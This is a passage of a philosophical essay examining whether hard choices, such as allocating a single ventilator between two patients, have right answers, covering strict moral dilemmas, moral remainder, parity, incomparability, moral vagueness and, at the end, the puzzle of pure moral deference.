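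The best evidence that the ventilator case has no right answer would be ethicists agreeing that neither patient had the better claim. If they all reached that conclusion after considering both patients carefully, and could explain why, the hospital would have good reason to stop looking for the right patient. If they disagreed about which patient should get the ventilator, the hospital should first check whether some of them had noticed a relevant difference that the others had missed.

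## Moral dilemmas in which every option is wrong

Ethicists who agree that neither ventilator patient has the better claim could still disagree about whether the doctor can choose rightly. Some would say she may give the machine to either one. Others would say she owes it to both, so she wrongs whichever one she turns away. If the second group is correct, she has no right option, which is one way premise (3) of the expertise argument could be true.

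In a *strict moral dilemma*, someone ought to do each of two things but cannot do both, and neither duty overrides the other. The last condition excludes many ordinary conflicts. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers whether to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Dilemmas*, this is a conflict but not a genuine dilemma, because protecting people from harm matters more here than returning what one has borrowed.

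Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, also excludes choices that are merely agonising, choices whose answer nobody can know, and choices between equally needy people when none of them has a particular claim to help. By contrast, Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, suggests that allocating ventilators may be the paradigm of a moral dilemma, because doctors ordinarily have a duty to save each of their patients. The ventilator case is therefore disputed, and philosophers more often argue about two other examples.

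### Sartre's student and Sophie's choice

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French forces, to avenge his brother and fight an evil regime. But he was his mother's one consolation, and she needed him at home. He could be fairly sure of helping her, whereas he might make no difference to the war.

Some philosophers think this uncertainty explains why the case seems so hard. If the student knew that he would make a real difference, he ought to join, and if he knew that he would make almost none, he ought to stay. On this view, the question has a right answer, but he lacks the facts to find it. Others think that the two duties are equally strong and that no further information would help.

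Missing facts are less likely to explain the dilemma in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes Sophie choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she refuses, the guards will kill both. She has the same reason to save each child, so she can't decide by asking which kind of duty matters more. Philosophers call such cases symmetrical.

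### The argument from logic

Two conflicting duties do not contradict each other by themselves. "The student ought to join" contradicts "it is not the case that he ought to join", but not "he ought to stay". To derive a contradiction, those who deny that moral dilemmas exist need two more principles. The first, *agglomeration*, is that if someone ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both. The second is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

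McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, sets out the argument formally. Applied to the student, it goes like this:

1. He ought to join the Free French.
2. He ought to stay with his mother.
3. He cannot do both.
4. If he ought to do each, he ought to do both (agglomeration).
5. So he ought to do both (from 1, 2 and 4).
6. If he ought to do both, he can do both ("ought" implies "can").
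7. So it is not the case that he ought to do both (from 3 and 6).

If O means "ought" and ◇ means "can", agglomeration is (OA & OB) → O(A & B), and the principle that "ought" implies "can" is OA → ◇A. Steps 5 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. Steps 1 to 3 describe the dilemma, so anyone who thinks the student faces a dilemma must reject step 4 or step 6.

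### Which principle to give up

In his 1965 essay *Ethical Consistency*, Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, explains that Williams thought moral conflicts come from the way the world happens to be, not from logic. Suppose Mary has promised to meet one friend at the airport and another at the gym, both at seven. She could keep both promises if the gym were inside the airport, but it is miles away. She can keep either promise but not both, and Williams thought that someone in this position similarly believes she ought to keep each promise, not that she ought to keep both.

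Beirlaen accepts this diagnosis but thinks that Williams should not have rejected agglomeration entirely. Suppose that Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform some other service, and that as a pacifist he ought not to fight. He should conclude that he ought to perform the other service, but he needs agglomeration to combine his two duties and reach that conclusion. Beirlaen therefore proposes that people may combine two duties only when they can fulfil both. This allows Smith's reasoning and avoids the contradiction in the student's case, because the student can't fulfil both duties.

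E. J. Lemmon and, later, Roger Trigg instead denied that "ought" implies "can". Walter Sinnott-Armstrong supported this view with a case that is not itself a dilemma. Adams ought to meet Brown in a bar at five, which means leaving work by half past four, but he decides to stay. If "ought" implies "can", then after half past four he no longer has a duty to meet Brown, so he seems to have escaped the duty by making himself unable to fulfil it. One could reply that Adams did wrong by staying at work, and that this is enough to explain why Brown can complain. The case also differs from that of Sartre's student, who did nothing to make himself unable to fulfil both of his duties.

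A second argument against dilemmas uses two principles that are harder to deny. The first is that nobody has both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. The second is that if doing one thing makes another unavoidable, anyone with a duty to do the first also has a duty to do the second. If the student stays with his mother, he can't join the Free French, so if he ought to stay, he ought not to join. But he also ought to join, which contradicts the first principle. Rejecting agglomeration doesn't avoid this contradiction, because the argument never combines the two duties.

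Defenders commonly respond by rejecting the second principle. This may be a smaller loss than it seems. Smith's reasoning also needs a version of that principle, but only one limited to what follows by logic alone, and the war, rather than logic, prevents the student from doing both. Giving up the first principle is more drastic. Lemmon himself thought that a logic of duty without it would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

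Both arguments show what someone has to give up to believe in strict dilemmas, but neither shows that giving it up is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns of a standoff if defenders' only reason for rejecting a principle is that it rules out dilemmas. Opponents face a similar difficulty if they insist on principles that defenders deny.

### Consistent rules can still conflict

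In 1980, the American philosopher and logician Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that a moral code can produce a dilemma even if its rules are consistent. She thought the common assumption that such rules must contradict each other set too high a standard for consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus* explains that she compared a moral code with a set of sentences. She argued that rules are consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible circumstances, just as sentences are consistent if they could all be true together.

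A defence lawyer, for example, must keep her clients' confidences and be candid with the court, which includes reporting a client's perjury. These rules are consistent, because she could follow both if her clients never lied, but they conflict when a client does lie. By contrast, Williams gives the example of a man who thinks he ought to avoid all blood sports and also ought to go foxhunting. He could not follow both rules in any circumstances.

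Marcus added that having only one rule would not prevent dilemmas. Someone whose only duty is to keep promises may have promised the same thing to two people and be able to give it to only one. Sayre-McCord, who rejects the idea of moral dilemmas, agrees that a theory with a single principle could generate them.

An expert in moral reasoning can therefore find a conflict in a hospital's rules that isn't a logical mistake. But a lawyer whose client has just lied wants to know whether to tell the court, and learning that her rules are consistent won't help her much.

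### What remains after the choice

Williams also based an argument for moral dilemmas on what people feel and owe after they choose. *Moral remainder* is the guilt, regret or duty to make amends left after a defensible choice. He thought moral conflicts leave a remainder because they are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs.

Danaher illustrates the difference by imagining he believes both that he married on a Friday and that he married on 18 November 2017. When he learns that the date was a Saturday, he drops the first belief entirely. But if he wants both a holiday in Aruba and a summer fellowship in New York, choosing Aruba doesn't remove his desire for New York. Even while enjoying the beach, he may wonder what he missed. Similarly, a doctor who saves one patient may still feel she has failed the other.

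Defenders of dilemmas turn this observation into an argument. Sartre's student will rightly feel guilty about abandoning his mother if he joins the Free French, and about not fighting if he stays. But guilt is appropriate only if he has done something wrong, so he will do wrong whatever he chooses.

McConnell replies that the feeling might be regret, which is appropriate whenever something good is lost or something bad happens, even unavoidably. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain she causes, but she has no reason to think she acted wrongly. The doctor who respects a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a transfusion may feel the same when her patient dies. Guilt, unlike regret, includes the belief that one has done wrong. Anyone who assumes that the student should feel guilty is therefore already assuming that he faces a dilemma, which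 the argument was meant to prove. Earl Conee made a similar objection in 1982, and Philippa Foot also criticised Marcus's view of guilt.

The argument is also weaker if people can naturally feel guilty without having done wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bill, who is driving safely when a seven-year-old boy sleds under his car and dies. Bill could not have seen the boy coming and did nothing wrong. Still, most people would understand if he felt guilty, and would find it strange if he calmly said that he owed the parents no apology. Even intense guilt after a hard choice is therefore weak evidence that the choice was wrong.

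Fives (2024) argues that Williams needs a further step to show why someone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. McConnell's account offers one explanation, that something of value was lost, but this explanation applies equally well when one duty clearly overrides the other.

### One standard, or one duty to do either

Act utilitarians judge each act by how much good it would produce. They treat rules about promises and harm only as guides, and when the rules conflict, they choose the act with the best outcome. John Stuart Mill thought that ethics must have a single ultimate standard, because if there were several, something else would have to settle conflicts between them. Ross rejected utilitarianism but agreed that real duties never conflict, though prima facie ones can.

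Danaher describes how a consequentialist might approach the case of a doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old. The doctor could estimate how many years of healthy life each patient would gain and save the one who would gain more. If the gains were equal, saving either would be permissible under act utilitarianism. Under this theory, the options are never all wrong, because at least one always does as much good as any other.

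This answer depends on measuring everything that matters on a single scale. Danaher, following the philosopher Lisa Tessman, doubts that people can do this, because values such as freedom and well-being seem too different and no person can replace another. Ten more years for one patient do not compensate the patient who dies. That seems true, but it may show only that the doctor should regret the death, not that she wronged anyone.

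Opponents of dilemmas have a simpler reply for symmetrical cases. Michael Zimmerman and others hold that Sophie can fulfil her duty because it is a single duty to save one child or the other, rather than a separate duty to each. Similarly, if a swimmer can reach only one of two drowning people, few would say she does wrong by saving only one. The reply is less convincing for Sophie because she has to name the child who will be killed, and choosing a child for death seems wrong in a way that failing to reach a drowning person does not.

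Sayre-McCord defends the single duty on moral grounds. He thinks that calling Sophie a wrongdoer misdescribes a victim, and that it is unfair to demand the impossible of anyone. He argues that we can revise any theory that allows dilemmas but accepts this point about fairness, so that it describes a morality that is fairer by the original theory's standards. The revised theory differs only in imposing one duty, to do either act, wherever the original would impose two duties that nobody could fulfil together.

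Sayre-McCord considers the objection that a fairer morality might not be the true one. After all, thinking of a fairer set of laws doesn't change the law. He replies that morality is different because finding one set of moral principles better than another is a reason to believe the better set. His argument is persuasive if "wrong" means that Sophie deserves blame. It has less force against someone who means only that she failed to give a child the protection she owed, and Sayre-McCord accepts that its strength depends on how much condemnation the word implies.

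### A verdict without a direction

Suppose that strict dilemmas exist and that the student faces one. It would then be wrong for him to join the Free French and also wrong for him to stay at home. This follows if nobody may violate a duty that nothing overrides, a view discussed in Encyclopedia.com's *Moral Dilemmas*. An expert might be more likely than the student to recognise that both options are wrong, and premise (1) would then give him a reason to believe her. But he wanted to know what to do, and her answer rules out both options.

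The dilemma therefore raises two questions: whether each option is wrong, and which one he should choose given that both are. The first has a determinate right answer. The second may not, and premise (2) applies only to the second. A theory can also fail to give guidance because it doesn't cover a case, which the philosopher Thomas Hill calls a gap. Someone in a strict dilemma is equally stuck, but because he cannot meet all of morality's requirements.

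The expertise argument doesn't require strict dilemmas to exist. If Sophie has a single duty, to save one child or the other, she does no wrong by saving one, but she still has no reason to choose one over the other. An opponent of dilemmas can therefore accept premise (3) for a different reason, that she may save either child and neither choice is better. To reject the premise, he would have to claim that one choice is better, which is hard to believe.

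### What an expert could still offer

An expert can help most before a dilemma arises. Marcus thought that people have a duty to arrange their lives and institutions so that they face as few dilemmas as possible, and that the unpleasant feeling of guilt motivates them to do so. An ethicist might warn a hospital against making one doctor responsible both for a patient's care and for a study that needs the patient to stay in it. She could also say that a plan to share ventilators with nearby hospitals would spare doctors some terrible choices. The question of whether such arrangements reduce conflicts has an answer, and she may be better placed than the doctors to find it. But Marcus later acknowledged that avoiding moral conflict can get in the way of a rich and fulfilling life.

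An expert could help someone facing a hard choice establish whether it is a strict dilemma, in which neither duty is stronger. She might ask Sartre's student how useful the Free French would find him, or whether anyone else could look after his mother. Even if he found these questions hard to answer, one duty might still be stronger than the other.

Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin (2023), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, propose software that would recognise dilemmas automatically. The user sets a minimum for each value, as a percentage of the best score an action could achieve. If she sets 80% for comfort and 75% for ecology, an action that scores 85% and 80% is acceptable, but one that scores 90% and 70% is not. The program reports a dilemma when no action meets every minimum. It could warn her, for example, that running the washing machine now might force the grid to use a coal plant.

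This might well alert people to conflicts they had overlooked, but it would not identify strict dilemmas, because a user can create a dilemma by raising her minimums and remove it by lowering them. Sophie can't escape hers by expecting less. Tassella and colleagues accept that a situation may count as a dilemma for one user but not another. They also recognise that any attempt to settle a genuine dilemma either relies on a debatable ranking of values or ends in admitting that no ethical choice is possible.

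Sometimes an expert could identify a lesser wrong. Sophie's third option is to refuse to choose, and an adviser could tell her that this would be worse because both children would die. McConnell would say that if one option is the least bad, it is what a person ought to do, so she faces no strict dilemma. Tessman's work suggests otherwise, because she thinks that violating some moral requirements causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. On that view, the least bad option could still be wrong. An expert could recommend it, but could not tell the person who took it that she had done nothing wrong.

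An expert may also know what someone owes to others after choosing. Ross thought that a person who rightly breaks a trivial promise to help someone in need should still make it up to the person she let down. Similarly, a doctor can owe honesty and care to the patient who doesn't get the ventilator, whether or not the doctor did anything wrong. Adam Smith used the word "piacular" for people like Oedipus who have something to atone for although they are not guilty.

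Danaher suggests that handing tragic choices to machines could relieve people of some of this burden, a reason for delegation that has little to do with expertise. Whether strict dilemmas exist also matters in practice to someone who has already chosen. An adviser should tell Sophie that she has nothing to forgive herself for if she was only a victim, but could not honestly say so if she did wrong.

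## Ties, incomparable options and vague moral answers

Even if strict dilemmas never occur, and a doctor does no wrong by giving the only ventilator to either of two patients, she may have no reason to prefer one patient over the other. The patients' claims might be exactly equal, or too different to rank, or the phrase "stronger claim" might be too vague to determine whose claim is stronger. An expert would have something different to find out in each case, and on one account of vagueness, even the vague case has a right answer.

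### Four ways for neither option to be better

Any comparison needs a respect in which to compare. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, points out that it means little to call Mozart better than Michelangelo without adding whether one means creativity, chess or spelling. For the ventilator, the respect is the strength of a patient's claim to treatment, which may be no more than a list of everything that bears on it. Four relations could then explain why neither of two options, A and B, seems better:

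- In an *exact tie*, A and B are equally good. Anything better than A is then also better than B.
- In *incomparability*, as the legal philosopher Joseph Raz uses the word, neither option is better and they are not equally good.
- In *parity*, which the philosopher Ruth Chang proposed, neither option is better and they are not equally good, but they are still comparable.
- In *vagueness*, it is neither true nor false that A is better than B, because the pair is a borderline case of "better". The philosopher John Broome thinks this explains the cases that other people call incomparable.

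Raz's definition would count options on a par as incomparable. Chang uses the word more narrowly, for options that cannot be compared at all. She thinks two things are comparable if some positive relation holds between them, such as "better than" or "at least as good as". A negative relation such as "not worse than" is not enough, because it only rules something out.

### A slight gain in prognosis

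A simple test, which Chang calls the small-improvement argument, can show that two options are not exactly tied. Raz applied it to a choice between careers in law and music, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of it back to the 1950s.

In the first case, the two patients are alike in every respect that ought to matter. If one patient's chance of survival improves slightly, his claim becomes slightly stronger than the other's, as we would expect if the two claims were tied.

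Now suppose that the patients differ. One is a nurse who caught the infection from her patients and has a 60% chance of surviving on the ventilator. The other is a teacher with a 70% chance. The doctor believes that the hospital owes something to people who fall ill while caring for others, but she also wants the ventilator to save a life. After careful thought, neither claim seems stronger to her. A new test result then raises the nurse's chance to 61%, and the doctor still can't say that the nurse's claim is stronger than the teacher's. If her judgements are correct, the argument goes like this:

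1. At 60%, neither the nurse's claim nor the teacher's is stronger.
2. The nurse's claim is stronger at 61% than at 60%.
3. At 61%, the nurse's claim is still not stronger than the teacher's.
4. So at 60%, the two claims were not equal.

If the two claims had been equal, anything stronger than the nurse's original claim would also have been stronger than the teacher's, which contradicts step 3. So none of the three standard relations (better, worse and equally good) held between them.

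Someone who thinks one percentage point is too trivial to affect anybody's claim will reject step 2, and the doctor would have to try a larger gain. Also, the test can rule out a tie but can't prove one. If the extra point did make the nurse's claim stronger, the two claims might have been tied, but hers might instead have already been on the verge of being stronger.

### Is the doctor just ignorant of the ranking?

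Perhaps the teacher's claim was slightly stronger and the doctor failed to see it. Step 1 would then be false, and the case would only be difficult to judge. Chang calls this objection simple but powerful and credits versions of it to Donald Regan and Christopher Gowans.

Chang's first answer concerns taste. Someone tries a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what she could be ignorant of, since she is the authority on what tastes better to her. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that her memory of the coffee might fade before she had finished savouring the tea, as had happened to him with whiskeys. Chang replies that the example could instead use two dresses hanging side by side.

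A doctor has no such authority over the strength of patients' claims. For cases like hers, Chang imagines a committee comparing the work of two philosophers, Aye and Bea. Its members read everything, consult colleagues around the world and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks they have positive evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is. Such judgements are common, and a sceptic has to explain why so many careful people make the same mistake. The challenge is reasonable, but the sceptic can partly answer it, because people who search hard for a difference and don't find one may easily conclude that none exists.

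Chang also gives a version that does not depend on anyone's judgement of a particular case. Suppose that a single percentage point can never turn the nurse's claim from weaker than the teacher's into stronger. Her claim is weaker at a 1% chance and stronger at 99%, so at some chance in between it must be neither. The claims cannot be equal at that point, because half a point less would then make hers weaker and half a point more would make it stronger. A single point would therefore turn her claim from weaker into stronger, which the supposition rules out.

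The supposition about a single point resembles the claim that one more hair can never make a bald man no longer bald, which leads to absurd results. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone does not rule out vagueness. If the case is vague, then at 61%, as at 60%, it is indeterminate whose claim is stronger.

### Chang's chaining argument

If none of the three standard relations holds between two options, Raz would call them incomparable. Chang thinks this is too quick, because there may be a fourth way for things to compare. Her argument starts from Mozart and Michelangelo:

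1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative.
2. Imagine a line of sculptors that runs from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one named Talentlessi. Each differs from the one before by a small loss in a single respect of creativity.
3. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable.
4. A small change in a single respect cannot make two comparable artists impossible to compare.
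5. So, working back up the line, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor on it, including Michelangelo.
6. None of the standard relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, so a fourth relation must. This is parity.

A doctor could imagine a similar series of cases, starting with one in which the nurse's chance of survival is low enough that the teacher's claim is plainly stronger, and then raising that chance a little in each later case.

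Step 4 is the weak point. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Comparability might fade out along the line of sculptors in the same way. If the phrase is precise instead, one small change could cross its boundary, and step 4 would need a separate defence.

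Chang replies to this and other criticisms in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*. She argues that "comparable" can be vague only if one of the relations that make things comparable is vague. But she grants that vagueness occurs in evaluative matters, even in hard cases, so this reply does not fully rule out Elson's objection. Another critic, Henrik Andersson, says she assumes what she needs to prove, because any difference between two things might consist of many small ones. She answers that step 4 is true only of certain cases, and asks readers to consider Mozart and Michelangelo for themselves. A reader who already doubts that the two can be compared will probably doubt step 4 too.

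### Broome's collapsing argument

Broome tries to show that if "better" is vague, no options are incomparable or on a par. He relies on the collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. The idea is that A has an advantage over B, and even a slight advantage makes it better, just as scales tip towards the heavier object.

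Keep the teacher's chance of survival at 70% and let the nurse's vary. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the two claims are incomparable when the nurse's chance is around 60%.
2. Her claim becomes stronger than the teacher's as her chance rises, but not at any exact point. At 80%, say, it is indeterminate whether her claim is stronger or the two are still incomparable.
3. So at 80% it is false that the teacher's claim is stronger, and not false that the nurse's is.
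4. By the collapsing principle, the nurse's claim is stronger at 80%.
5. This contradicts step 2, so a range of incomparable claims cannot have a vague edge.
6. But "stronger" is vague, so there is no such range.

Replacing "incomparable" with "on a par" gives an argument against parity. Broome concludes that around 60% it is merely indeterminate whose claim is stronger. The principle does not undermine that view, because it applies only when one of the two claims is definitely not the stronger.

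Most critics attack the collapsing principle itself. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, calls it dubious, and Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, argues it is either false or empty. He thinks anyone who accepts it can derive a contradiction from the claim that something is a borderline case of a vague word. The principle could then be true only if there were no borderline cases, in which case it would have nothing to apply to.

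The Israeli protocol's priority for health workers illustrates the problem with the collapsing principle. Suppose one of two otherwise equal patients helps on a ward for a few hours a month, so it is indeterminate whether she counts as a health worker. If she does, her claim is stronger, and if she doesn't, the claims are equal. So it is false that the other patient's claim is stronger, but not false that hers is. The collapsing principle therefore implies that hers is definitely stronger, as it would be if she worked there full time. But whether her claim is stronger depends entirely on whether she is a health worker, which is still indeterminate.

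Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker version of the principle to avoid such counterexamples. Other philosophers have separated the two halves of Broome's position. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, builds a formal model that allows both vagueness and several kinds of incomparability. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these choices without the collapsing principle. So Broome may be right about the nurse and the teacher even if his best-known argument fails.

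Chang has another argument against vagueness. If it is vague whether a man is bald, people can settle the question by deciding to call him bald. Deciding to call the nurse's claim stronger would not settle whether it is. Some of Chang's opponents suggest that such questions only seem to stay open because so much is at stake. She replies that the question also stays open when a teacher has to judge which of two very different finger paintings by children is more beautiful, even though little is at stake. This is a good reason to doubt that the difficulty lies only in our words. It has less force against the view that the strength of a claim is itself indeterminate, since no decision about words would be expected to change that.

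### How small a risk is too small?

Vagueness can also affect a single moral word, such as "permissible". Suppose a patient with a high fever is confused and refuses an injection. Most doctors would think it permissible to override his refusal if he has a 50% chance of dying without the injection, but not if the risk is one in a million. A difference of a hundredth of a percentage point seems too small to matter, but enough of these steps lead from the first risk to the second. Philosophers call this a sorites series. Some of the risks in the middle appear to be borderline cases.

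Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, gives the example of a father watching his two-year-old in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for 30 seconds, or 31. She discusses three accounts of such cases.

On the *epistemic* account, there is an exact cutoff that nobody knows. A risk of 3.27% might justify the injection while one of 3.26% does not. Timothy Williamson explains this ignorance by the way words get their meanings. If people had used "bald" slightly differently, it would have had a different cutoff, so even someone who named the right number of hairs would be right only by luck. On this account, every risk has a determinate right answer, and borderline cases do not support premise (3). An expert could not know the answer near the cutoff, but she might be more reliable farther from it. Suppose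 that the cutoff is 3%, that she judges correctly whenever the risk is more than one point away, and that a junior doctor does so only when it is more than four points away. He then has good reason to rely on her at a risk of 6%, but little reason to at 3.01%.

On the *semantic* account, people have never settled exactly what "permissible" means. Several precise meanings fit the way they use the word, and when the risk is borderline, the injection is permissible on some of them but not on others. The claim that the doctor may give it is then neither true nor false. An expert could know that the case is borderline, but there would be no further answer to know.

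Schoenfield thinks that both accounts give linguistic habits too much influence over morality. She imagines a couple agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. An anthropologist gives them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". They find that every meaning consistent with local usage permits the abortion, and are relieved. This is an absurd way to resolve a moral doubt, especially for a moral realist, although surveying usage would be a sensible way to find out who counts as bald.

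*Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness* (2019) replies that Schoenfield assumes that linguistic data can resolve a moral indeterminacy. If the case is borderline, the data will show only that usage leaves it open. But the couple don't know in advance whether their case is borderline, and on this account the data could still show that it isn't. In *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, Hawthorne (2022) defends the epistemic account against recent objections.

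Schoenfield prefers the *worldly* account, on which the moral facts themselves are vague. She borrows a test from the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, on which vagueness is worldly if it would remain even among people who spoke a perfect language and knew everything. An expert could recognise a borderline risk, but even an omniscient expert could not state the cutoff, because there would be none. Schoenfield argues by eliminating the other two accounts, and her conclusion applies only to realists who accept moral vagueness. She acknowledges that someone who finds worldly vagueness unbelievable could instead reject realism or deny that morality is vague.

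Whichever of these accounts is correct, an expert can help a hospital choose a threshold. She could warn it that a threshold of 40% would let patients die needlessly, and that a threshold of one in a million would permit forced treatment when the risk is almost zero. The hospital could then choose a threshold from the range that remains, but it should not claim to have discovered the correct one.

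### Excluding inferior options

An expert can sometimes reject an option without ranking the best ones. Suppose a second nurse also needs the ventilator and is just like the first, except that his chance of survival is lower, at 55%. His claim is weaker than hers, so he should not get the ventilator while she needs it. If her claim exactly equalled the teacher's, his would also be weaker than the teacher's. But if her claim and the teacher's are incomparable, on a par or vaguely related, his may not be definitely weaker than the teacher's. A doctor who compared him only with the teacher could therefore miss the reason to exclude him.

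A rule can also exclude too many options. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that when options can be on a par, we should not always reject a plan because another would be better for someone and not worse for anyone. For example, suppose a hospital is choosing among four plans for two long-term patients, and that for each patient the daily pain-free hours in the table are on a par with the alert hours.

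| Plan | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 pain-free hours | 5 alert hours |
| 2 | 9 pain-free hours | 10 pain-free hours |
| 3 | 6 alert hours | 9 pain-free hours |
| 4 | 5 alert hours | 6 alert hours |

Plan 1 is better than plan 2 for the first patient and not worse for the second, so the rule rejects plan 2. For similar reasons, it rejects plan 3 in favour of plan 2, plan 4 in favour of plan 3, and plan 1 in favour of plan 4, which leaves the hospital with no plans. An expert would replace "not worse for anyone" with "at least as good for everyone else", and then none of the four plans would rule out another.

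### Recognising which relation holds

The small-improvement test gives an expert a way to tell the doctor that two claims are not tied. This matters in practice because one extra percentage point should decide between patients who were exactly equal, but need not decide between the nurse and the teacher. (GenEth's verdict that each of two actions is preferable to the other would not reveal this difference.)

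The small-improvement test does not distinguish incomparability, parity and vagueness, because slightly improving one option can leave the choice open in all three. Philosophers still disagree, after decades of work, about which of the three explains hard choices, so an ethicist who told a doctor that two patients were definitely on a par would be claiming more than her field can support.

Whether the distinction affects what the doctor may do depends on what justifies a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one theory that requires an option to be at least as good as every alternative, and another that requires only that it not be worse than any. If the nurse's and the teacher's claims are incomparable, the first theory justifies neither choice and the second justifies either. Chang holds that a justified choice requires some positive relation between the options, and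 parity would be enough. Even if the claims are incomparable, treating either patient would clearly be better than leaving the ventilator unused.

The encyclopedia also describes Rabinowicz's proposal that two options are on a par if it is rational to prefer either one to the other. If he is right, two ethicists could favour different patients without either making a mistake. Neither ethicist's preference would then give the doctor a reason to think one patient had the better claim.

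### Choices that add up to a loss

A series of choices can do harm even if each one seems reasonable. Suppose a hospital pays for 100 dialysis sessions a month and could instead pay for 400 home nursing visits, and neither option seems better. The same is true of 400 visits and 95 sessions. The hospital might switch from 100 sessions to 400 visits, and later from 400 visits to 95 sessions. Each switch might seem reasonable, but the hospital would end up with five fewer sessions a month than it started with.

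| Step | The hospital gives up | The hospital gets | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 sessions | 400 visits | Neither seems better |
| 2 | 400 visits | 95 sessions | Neither seems better |
| 3 | 95 sessions | 98 sessions (the original 100, less a fee worth 2) | 98 sessions are better |

The hospital started with 100 sessions and now has 98. An expert can identify the loss by comparing the start with the end, without deciding how many visits a session is worth.

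If 100 sessions and 400 visits were exactly equal, the visits would be better than 95 sessions, and step 2 would be a mistake. The vagueness view also implies that at least one step was a mistake, but it may be indeterminate which. Any precise ranking places 400 visits either below 100 sessions, which makes step 1 a mistake, or at least level with them, which makes step 2 a mistake. If the sessions and visits are on a par or incomparable, neither step need have been a mistake.

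Chang thinks people may rationally accept ending up worse off after a series of hard choices. She imagines a world where it is always obvious whether one option is better or the two are equal. People there would only have to do as they were told, even about when to toss a coin. In her view, hard choices let people change direction in life, and an interior designer who leaves for a banking job slightly worse than one she once turned down need not regret it. Broome agrees that ending up worse off is not always irrational, but he requires that the person disown her earlier choice.

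These replies are more convincing for a person's own career than for a hospital's budget. Someone who changes her mind about banking bears most of the consequences herself, but the patients who would have had the two lost sessions can fairly complain that the hospital should have looked ahead. Delegates who make many choices for other people therefore have a special reason to consult someone who keeps track of the whole series.

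### Settling the matter by commitment

Chang also proposes a way to choose between options on a par. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes *given reasons*, which come from facts about the options, from *will-based reasons*, which people create by committing themselves. When given reasons cannot settle a choice, a person can commit to one option and so gain a reason to choose it and stick to it.

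Suppose a woman with advanced cancer is choosing between a treatment that would probably give her a few more months and one that would leave her more alert, and the two are on a par. She might commit herself to being fully present with her grandchildren for as long as she can. On Chang's view, that commitment gives her a new reason to choose the second treatment.

If this is right, a delegate who chose for her would be doing something different in kind from a radiologist, who reads a scan better than the patient could. An oncologist who picked the second treatment would not be finding an answer that the woman had missed, and he could not make her commitment for her. He could still tell her what each treatment would be like and warn her if a third were worse than both, but after that his expertise would give him no advantage.

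Chang's account applies less easily to the nurse and the teacher. If the doctor commits herself to the nurse, the teacher has no obvious reason to accept the result, because his life depends on it. A hospital may do better with a fair procedure, such as a lottery.

Broome doubts that choosing an option always adds value to it. A person can decide on a law career, and stick to it for consistency, without having made law any better for her than music. The woman's commitment to a treatment might similarly show what she has decided without giving her a new reason for it. Chang can reply that her claim is about reasons, not about how good the treatments are, and that people can create these reasons only when the given ones don't settle the choice. But it remains puzzling that someone could gain a reason for either treatment simply by committing to it.

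Delegation and commitment may also be less different than they seem. The woman could commit herself in advance to whatever her daughter chooses. Chang might say that she has then committed herself to trusting her daughter, not to being alert. That seems right, but the woman may not want to commit herself to anything more, and this kind of trust doesn't require her daughter to know more about cancer or ethics than she does.

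## Why taking moral conclusions from an expert is disputed

Suppose a doctor is unsure whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. Suppose also that there is a right answer, the hospital's ethicist knows it, and the doctor has good reason to trust her. Under premise (1) of the expertise argument, expertise can justify relying on someone only if that person is more likely to be right. The ethicist meets this condition, but the premise leaves open whether meeting it is enough. Many philosophers think something goes wrong if the doctor simply believes the ethicist's verdict, though they would not object to his believing a radiologist about a scan.

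### McGrath's puzzle

Sarah McGrath named the problem in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). In her interview with Pierson and Gibert, she illustrates it with two cases. A driver who would have turned right turns left because his wife has a better sense of direction. Another man gives up meat because his wife told him eating it was wrong, although it still seems fine to him. Deferring seems sensible in the first case but odd in the second, even if the wife is correct about meat.

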